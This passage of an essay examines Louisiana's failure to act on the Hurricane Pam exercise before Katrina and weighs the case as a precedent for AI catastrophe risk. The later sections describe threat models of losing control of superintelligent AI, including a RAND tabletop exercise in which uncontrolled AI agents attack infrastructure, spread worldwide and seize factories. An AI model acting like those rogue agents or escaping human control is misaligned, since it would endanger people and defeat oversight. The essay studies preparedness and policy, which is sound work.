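The region's flood defences as a whole fit the first three traits well. Louisiana was losing 25 square miles of protective wetland a year, and a federal programme with $40 million a year was preventing only about 2 percent of the loss. A 2001 plan to rebuild the delta with river sediment would have cost two or three billion dollars. The federal government expected the state to match each federal dollar, but Louisiana could find only 15 to 25 cents. Irons had little evidence on the fourth trait because the Corps had not yet released the documents. The canal walls fit the definition poorly, since the Corps had the data but lacked the insight.

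Bazerman and Watkins also think people won't pay to prevent a problem that they have not experienced and "cannot imagine with great specificity". Hurricane Pam is a good test of this, because it gave officials a very specific disaster to imagine. Afterwards the state wanted another exercise just as large, which fits their theory. But an exercise can make a danger vivid only to the people who take part, and the most senior leaders had stayed away. The officials who came could not commit much money.

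Robert Meyer, who studies decision-making at the Wharton School, asks in *Why We Under-Prepare for Hazards* how a storm as predictable as Katrina could do so much harm. His best example is Hurricane Ivan, which caused a full evacuation of the same coast in September 2004 and exposed many of the same weaknesses. The paper's abstract mistakenly says that the Pam exercise took place just weeks before Katrina and that its simulated storm breached the levees, and these errors make the warning look closer to Katrina than it was. In a later book, *The Ostrich Paradox*, Meyer and the economist Howard Kunreuther blamed poor preparation on six biases: myopia, amnesia, optimism, inertia, simplification and herding.

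Amnesia hardly fits New Orleans, as Louisiana's planners had been talking about Hurricane Georges for six years. Inertia does fit, and near misses probably made it worse. When an evacuation ends in traffic jams, officials learn to manage traffic, as Louisiana's did. But when the flood doesn't come, nobody drowns for lack of a bus, so the shortage of buses is easier to ignore. Psychology is hard to accept as a full explanation because everyone has these biases. The Dutch presumably have them too, yet they build their sea defences to a much higher standard.

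### Votes for relief

Perhaps politicians neglect preparedness because voters don't reward it. The best-known evidence comes from Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*. They collected county-level results for the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, together with disaster damage and federal spending in the three years before each one. Then they estimated an equation of this form:

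vote share of the president's party = county effect + year effect + a × damage + b × relief + c × preparedness + d × previous vote share

Relief and preparedness are measured as logarithms of spending per person. The county effect controls for whatever is constant about a place, such as being on a hurricane coast, and the year effect controls for national swings. The regression therefore tests whether a county votes differently when its own spending changes.

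Relief spending wins votes. In the fuller version of the model, the coefficient on relief, b, is 0.454, with a standard error of 0.133. Increasing relief from $1 to $10 per person therefore gains the president's party about 0.77 percentage points, at a cost of roughly $27,000 per extra vote. The coefficient on preparedness, c, is slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, a ratio of about 16 to 1.

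Healy and Malhotra also estimated that a 1 percent increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105 percent, which saved $7.37 per dollar spent. Counting later years as well, with allowances for interest and wear, they get about $15. People often quote the $15 figure, usually without its uncertainty. The standard error on the 0.105 is 0.042, so a 95 percent interval for the $15 runs from roughly $3, which would still be a good return, to $27. The estimate is also an average over projects that governments chose to fund, and the next project may be worth less.

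The word "myopic" in the title is harder to defend. The effects of spending were about the same size over one year as over three, whereas merely short-sighted voters should respond most to spending just before an election. Voters also did not reward preparedness projects that began and finished within one presidential term. They rewarded money paid directly to individuals but not relief for collective purposes, such as clearing debris, so they may simply prefer direct payments.

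A later survey experiment, *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, found the public equally interested in preparedness and relief. People may vote differently from how they answer surveys, but the result suggests that politicians could win support for preparedness if they tried. Living with the danger doesn't seem to increase support much, since people in hurricane and wildfire zones are no keener than others on paying for preparedness.

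New Orleans does not fit the theory well. From 1988 the Orleans Levee Board hired a lobbyist and campaigned in Washington for higher canal walls at federal expense. When it won, its members and the state's legislators celebrated on local television. Evidently politicians saw some credit to be gained from flood protection when the project was large and visible to voters, but they could expect none for the depth of the steel beneath the walls or for a contract with bus drivers.

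### Hindsight and the cost of acting

People who judge these decisions now know which disaster happened, so they may overestimate how foreseeable it was, a tendency called hindsight bias. New Orleans was one of 25 disaster scenarios on FEMA's list, and if an earthquake had destroyed San Francisco in 2005, people would be writing about the neglected plans for that instead. New Orleans had also escaped serious damage from Hurricanes Georges, Lili and Ivan, and planners expected the kind of storm the levees were meant to stop only once in 200 to 300 years.

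This is a fair defence of officials who had not finished everything within 13 months, but a weaker one for the previous five years. FEMA had placed New Orleans near the top of its list before the storm, so critics did not invent the city's priority in hindsight. The official odds also seem to understate the risk. Irons counted five hurricanes of Category 3 or above that had come ashore within 75 miles of the city since 1950, about one every 11 years, although only Betsy had been a major hit.

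Scarce money excuses the failure to rebuild the delta, but not the failure to find $15,000 for travel or to sign up drivers. These steps were cheap enough to be worth taking for several of the 25 scenarios, and drivers' contracts would have been useful in any hurricane.

The canal walls are a harder case. Rogers and colleagues put the property damage from the three canal breaches at $27 billion or more, about 270 times what the Corps had saved on steel. If longer steel would have held, then even at odds of 1 in 270 a year, the expected loss was about $100 million a year, so one year of added risk roughly cancelled the whole saving. The saving was nowhere near worth the risk, but the engineers didn't know they were taking it, so the complaint about hindsight has some force here. An outside review of the 1985 test would have been a cheap precaution.

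### Reform and repetition

Congress passed the Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act in 2006. The act kept FEMA in the Department of Homeland Security but restored its responsibility for preparedness and required its head to have experience in emergency management. Louisiana replaced New Orleans's levee boards with regional ones whose members needed professional expertise.

The Corps rebuilt the defences for about $14 billion. It put gates and large pumping stations at the mouths of the canals and repaired the breaches with sturdier T-walls, which have a broad base and deep supports. Hurricane Ida came ashore as a Category 4 storm on 29 August 2021, exactly 16 years after Katrina. The levees around New Orleans held, though the surge that reached the city's defences was lower than Katrina's. Ida strengthened so quickly that the city had no time to organise contraflow, and the mayor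 did not order people inside the levees to leave. The storm cut off the city's power for days in late-summer heat.

FEMA improved less. *Recurring Problems Hinder Federal Disaster Response and Recovery Efforts* (2018), by the House Oversight Committee's majority staff, compared the hurricanes of 2017 with the findings on Katrina. Only 56 percent of FEMA's incident-management staff held the right certification when Hurricane Harvey struck Texas. In Puerto Rico, Hurricane Maria knocked out communications much as Katrina had in 2005, and in the first week federal responders knew nothing about the state of more than half the island's hospitals. The committee credited FEMA with progress on contracts. But it also found that between 2013 and 2017 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general had issued a series of reports that all judged FEMA effective, and that the inspector general's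 own staff called them "feel good reports". The inspector general later withdrew them, but until then they would have made it harder for FEMA to learn from its mistakes.

The closest parallel to Hurricane Pam is Crimson Contagion, a 2019 federal exercise that simulated an influenza pandemic beginning in China and killing 586,000 Americans. Covid-19 arrived a few months after officials drafted their findings, which included confusion over who was in charge and shortages of protective equipment. In his column *COVID-19*, Eric Holdeman, a former emergency manager from the Seattle area, compared the two exercises and complained that "lessons learned" almost always turn out to be "lessons observed". Many people in the field have had the same experience, but two famous cases can't establish how often it happens, because people rarely write about exercises that no disaster followed or whose lessons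 officials quietly applied.

In August 2025, days before the twentieth anniversary of Katrina, more than 180 current and former FEMA employees sent Congress a letter called the Katrina Declaration. They warned that staff cuts and inexperienced leaders were undoing the 2006 reforms and could lead to another catastrophe on the same scale. FEMA put some of those who signed by name on leave.

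## The case as a precedent in arguments about AI

Few writers on AI have used Katrina as a precedent, and hardly any mention Hurricane Pam. The best-known comparison is in *Warnings*, a 2017 book by Richard Clarke, once the White House's chief counter-terrorism adviser, and R.P. Eddy, who had worked at the National Security Council. They use the name "Cassandra", from the princess in Greek myth whose true prophecies nobody believed, for an expert who foresees a disaster but can't get anyone to act. According to Mal Warwick on Books, the book tells the stories of eight past Cassandras, one of them from New Orleans, and seven people who were warning at the time of dangers that included AI.

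The book treats Katrina and AI as examples of the same pattern. When Clarke and Eddy wrote about AI for the news site GeekWire, they used a different precedent, the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after engineers had warned about its O-ring seals. They asked whether Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who thinks superintelligent machines will probably destroy humanity, was a modern Cassandra, and left the question open.

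Later writers have mostly picked other disasters too. The Center for AI Policy, in *Preparedness* (2024), cited Hurricanes Helene and Milton when it asked Congress for exercises that simulate AI catastrophes. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a chapter on ignored dangers whose examples include Chernobyl and the Titanic, according to Ethics Unwrapped. Pam does appear in a newspaper column by Tures, *Applying the lessons of Hurricane Pam to climate change*, but it isn't about AI.

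Hurricane Pam would be a better precedent than the Titanic for people who worry about AI. Yudkowsky and Soares use the Titanic to show how hard it is to believe in a disaster that everyone considers unthinkable, but Louisiana's officials had been thinking about a disaster like Katrina for years.

### Clarke and Eddy's test

The Katrina chapter of *Warnings* is about researchers at Louisiana State University's Hurricane Center, according to a 2017 review in The Washington Times. The best known of them, Ivor van Heerden, had been modelling a flooded New Orleans since 2001 and trying to make officials listen, as NOVA's *The Man Who Predicted Katrina* recounts. He is an unusual Cassandra, though, because officials did listen. PBS's *The Man Who Knew* describes him showing FEMA staff one of these flood models at the Pam exercise.

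To separate real Cassandras from the rest, the book has a test called the Cassandra Coefficient. The user rates four things as high, medium, low or absent, with the help of 24 factors. These are some of them:

- **The warning.** Has such a disaster happened before? Do experts wrongly agree that it won't?
- **The decision-makers.** Do so many people share responsibility that nobody acts? Does the remedy offend their ideology?
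- **The person giving the warning.** Is this a proven expert who relies on data? (An off-putting personality also counts in the warning's favour.)
- **The critics.** Do they have a personal or professional stake in dismissing the danger?

Many of these factors explain why people ignore warnings, whether the warnings are true or false. Responsibility, for example, can be just as scattered when the danger is imaginary. The test is therefore better at identifying neglected warnings than true ones, and it may not be very good at either. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018), by a blogger who picks companies to invest in for a living, applies the test to the warnings about Bernard Madoff's fraud. The person giving the warning scored high, the decision-makers moderate, and the warning and the critics low. Based on those scores, the reviewer would have given the warning fairly low priority, even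 though it was correct. For several other cases, the reviewer's answer was "maybe".

Clarke described a simpler check in a talk at MIT. Real Cassandras give their data to other experts and say "prove me wrong", and nobody can, according to MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings*. This check works well for a flood model, which another laboratory can rerun. It works less well for superintelligence, because the most important claims are about machines that don't exist yet, so neither critics nor supporters can test them with data.

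### The argument in five steps

The argument from Pam to AI would run roughly like this:

1. Experts forecast that AI could cause a catastrophe.
2. The institutions that could prevent it accept the forecast.
3. In New Orleans, institutions accepted a forecast of catastrophe and still did not act in time.
4. The causes of that failure are present in AI too.
5. So acceptance of AI risk is no assurance of action.

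The conclusion is modest, and one clear case is almost enough to establish it. Showing that governments will *probably* fail to act on AI requires the fourth premise and much more evidence.

The first premise is easy to support. In late 2025, researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 specialists in AI risk, from 37 countries, about 24 kinds of risk over the next five years. According to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the specialists judged that, on current trends, 18 of the 24 each had more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The researchers defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable harm. Most estimates of Katrina's damage exceed $100 billion, so some of the specialists may have been imagining something closer to Katrina than to human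 extinction. Specialists in AI risk also presumably take it more seriously than the average computer scientist does.

The second premise is only partly true so far. Many insiders accept the danger. Paul Christiano used to run OpenAI's work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. When he joined the company's board in September 2026, he wrote that without better alignment people would "permanently lose control" of superintelligence and that most of them could die, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The same week, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, wrote that executives express more fear in private than to the press (The Washington Times, 2026), though this is one person's account.

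But one board member's worry doesn't show that an institution has accepted a forecast. FEMA had ranked a New Orleans flood among the country's three worst dangers and paid for a plan to deal with it, and few governments have gone that far with AI. The people who accept AI risk most readily may be more like Louisiana's planners, who were convinced but had no money, than like the leaders who stayed away from the exercise.

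On the fourth premise, Peter Slattery, one of the researchers behind the survey, told MIT Sloan that competition gives AI companies and governments little incentive to slow down or spend enough on safety, and that the people best placed to reduce the risks are not the ones most likely to suffer from them. The Army Corps of Engineers was in a similar position in New Orleans, but nobody there stood to profit from a weak floodwall. AI companies make money from the systems that create the risk, so their incentives look worse.

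### Known odds and agreed experts

Forecasters have long records of hurricanes, which recur every few years, but there is no such record for AI catastrophes. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) states that no scientific method exists for working out the odds and that the estimates depend on who is giving them.

Clarke's MIT talk contains a partial reply. Clarke describes a "first occurrence syndrome", in which people discount anything that has "never happened before" in their own memory. New Orleans had never flooded as badly as it did in Katrina. Officials had statistics for storms but not for the flood they needed to plan for, and they knew even less about how many people it would kill.

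Anyone could use storm records to estimate what a stronger floodwall was worth, but nobody can make a similar estimate for precautions against AI risks with much confidence. That is a reason to be less sure of the AI forecast, but not to expect faster action. Officials who put off dealing with a danger they could calculate will find it even easier to put off one whose odds anybody can dispute.

The disagreement among experts is a more serious problem. They dispute the basic danger of AI, whereas scientists agreed that New Orleans could flood and argued about the death toll. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argued that nobody had observed sustained self-improvement or lethal misalignment in AI, and that talk of extinction distracts people from surveillance, lost jobs and the concentration of power. El Louadi's description of the models of the time as "narrow" was already hard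 to defend a year later, but the models' progress doesn't settle whether a superintelligent one would turn on people.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that experts may never agree on what any single observation means, partly because AI developers have an incentive to play down bad signs, even to themselves (*Will there be warning shots?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). They may be right about the incentive, but someone who was wrong about AI could explain away critics the same way.

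*Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, an August 2026 opinion piece in the Oman Observer, offers a better reply. It argues that if the worst outcomes are preventable, the time to prevent them will come before the evidence is complete. A person can accept this without thinking that catastrophe is likely. But it doesn't settle the question most of the real arguments are about, which is how much to spend or sacrifice based on incomplete evidence.

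### Remedies, choices and second chances

The next objection is that everyone knew what to do about flooding, which was to build better levees and hire buses, but nobody knows how to make a superintelligent machine safe. The MIT survey suggests that this lack of a known remedy applies to only some AI risks. When the researchers asked the experts to assume "pragmatic mitigations" (reasonable and cost-effective measures), the number of risks with more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophe fell from 18 to five. So the experts think these measures would make a real difference to at least 13 of the risks, though a risk just under 10 percent is still worrying.

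The remedies in New Orleans were also less obvious than they now seem, since higher canal walls would not have fixed the weak foundations. The shortage of evacuation buses is a better comparison for AI, because officials knew exactly what they lacked and it was cheap. The objection that the remedy is unknown still holds for aligning superintelligence. Failing to fund the research might repeat the mistake made after Pam, but failing to solve a hard scientific problem would not.

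AI is also, in principle, an easier problem than a hurricane, because people can decide not to build it and a company can stop training a model. The company also knows its own schedule, while Louisiana had less than three days' notice that Katrina was heading there.

Clarke and Eddy doubted that the choice would matter much in practice. They expected people to pursue superintelligence "relentlessly" because of what it promises, and pointed out that no international body could keep track of every attempt. Restraint would also require a much greater sacrifice than paying for bus contracts, since it would mean giving up a valuable technology, possibly to a rival. The comparison with a storm is slightly misleading, because the centre of New Orleans flooded through walls that engineers had designed badly. People are more responsible for a disaster if they can avoid it, but New Orleans gives little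 reason to think they are more likely to act to prevent it.

The last difference is that New Orleans survived and got better defences, whereas there would be no second attempt if AI killed everyone or took permanent control. Supporters of the precedent can reply that this makes prevention more important, and it does. But it also rules out learning from the disaster, which was the one thing that eventually worked in New Orleans.

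People might instead learn from smaller AI disasters, known in AI policy as "warning shots". Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a clear one will come, because an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet. Another worry is that a small AI accident could lead to good defences against only that particular accident, much as New Orleans officials learned from near misses to manage traffic but not to find bus drivers.

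### Selection bias

Eddy and Clarke claimed that for nearly every catastrophe there had been an expert who predicted it and was ignored, according to a news story reposted on EU-Digest. Even if that is true, it is very little help in deciding whether to believe the next warning.

Suppose that over 20 years experts give 1,000 warnings, each about a different disaster. In 950 cases there is no real danger. In the other 50 the danger is real, and governments act in time to prevent 40 of the disasters, but the other 10 happen.

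- A historian who starts with the disasters finds that experts predicted all 10 and governments prevented none.
- An official who starts with the warnings finds that 5 percent were right, and that governments dealt with 80 percent of the real dangers.

Both describe the same 20 years. The historian's method makes warnings look too reliable because it leaves out the false alarms, and governments too negligent because it leaves out their successes.

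Both effects appear in the cases in *Warnings*. The book includes an analyst who foresaw Citigroup's near-collapse in 2008, but Bayesian Investor points out that thousands of equally competent people are always warning about some company, and sensibly ignores most of them. In Japan, where many people warned that tsunami defences were inadequate, officials believed at least one of them and properly protected a nuclear site that is much less famous than Fukushima. Sometimes it's hard to tell a false alarm from a success. The review lists the Y2K computer bug among the failed warnings, but programmers spent years fixing it, so perhaps the warning worked.

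People chose Katrina as a precedent because the disaster happened. Its forecasters were right about the flood, but that doesn't make forecasts about AI any more likely to be right. Nobody can use Katrina to estimate how often governments neglect dangers they have acknowledged, either. That would require listing acknowledged dangers, including the unremarkable ones, and checking what became of each.

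### Emergency exercises for AI

Officials and researchers have begun to hold exercises for AI emergencies. Pam is probably more useful as a guide to these exercises than as evidence about AI itself.

The US government held its first AI tabletop exercise with private companies on 13 June 2024. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which like FEMA is part of the Department of Homeland Security, brought together more than 50 AI experts from government and industry for four hours, according to WaterISAC's *AI Preparedness/Resilience* (2024). In two parts of the scenario highlighted by the law firm Alston & Bird, criminals used AI to write deceptive e-mails and tricked an employee into downloading a malicious model. Inside Cybersecurity's *CISA, industry partners conduct artificial intelligence tabletop exercise to inform upcoming playbook* (2024) reported that the organisers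 defined their subject as incidents that threaten the "confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of computer systems. This is the normal language of computer security, and it describes something very different from the loss of control that worries Christiano.

CISA, however, held a second exercise, which it describes in its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, and in January 2025 it published the playbook that the two exercises were meant to inform. Pam's organisers did not get that far in 13 months. But the playbook is a guide to sharing information about incidents, and CISA describes the sharing as voluntary.

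The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, has run a more ambitious exercise called Robot Insurgency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the two-hour exercise, in which players act as the president's senior security advisers. In the first half, a huge cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. A week later in the story, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents that nobody controls, and that the agents have spread around the world and begun taking over factories.

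The players couldn't choose a response without knowing who had launched the attack. They wanted to prepare for war if it was China, but if it was a rogue AI they needed China's help quickly, and they could hardly do both. They also wanted to shut down the most dangerous systems but didn't know which those were, or whether the government could shut them down. They said the United States hadn't done the thinking or built the capabilities needed for a plan.

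RAND's exercise has the same gap as Pam. It begins after the disaster has started, and only some groups went back to consider how to prevent it. Smith and colleagues justify this by arguing that the effects of very advanced AI are so uncertain that government policy will probably develop through crises. They may well be right, but FEMA's planners also had a sensible reason for leaving out mitigation.

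RAND has improved on Pam in other ways. Its researchers publish their results and use several scenarios, while Pam's planners had only one storm. Rich Girven, who works on the project, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios within about a year. But the RAND exercises are much smaller. All 52 runs took about 1,400 hours of players' time. If Pam's 300 participants worked eight-hour days, they put in about 12,000 hours in the main five days alone. Most of them would also have had to run the real response. In Robot Insurgency, only 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts.

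Robot Insurgency was followed mainly by more exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten more, with 119 participants, about an AI-designed virus that escapes and causes a pandemic. It too lists capabilities and playbooks that somebody could develop. RAND can't give orders to government departments, so it would be unfair to blame it for this. But the participants in the Hurricane Pam exercise also produced a good list, and they never settled who would supply the buses on it.

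An AI exercise could avoid that mistake by ending with a few signed commitments. For instance, the players in Robot Insurgency wanted to be able to isolate an infected data centre. That would require a named official with the legal power to order it before anyone has declared an emergency, and someone on duty at the company with the authority to comply. The organisers would have to invite people senior enough to agree to this, and reserve some money to check a few months later that the arrangement still worked.

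The closest thing to Pam so far may be a modest exercise that the Center for AI Policy ran with Fairfax County, Virginia, in the county's emergency services building. The center's *CAIP Convenes Tabletop Exercise on AI Threats to Emergency Response* describes how local, state and federal officials who would have to respond to such emergencies worked through problems that existing AI tools could cause them, and threats that experts expected within six to twelve months.
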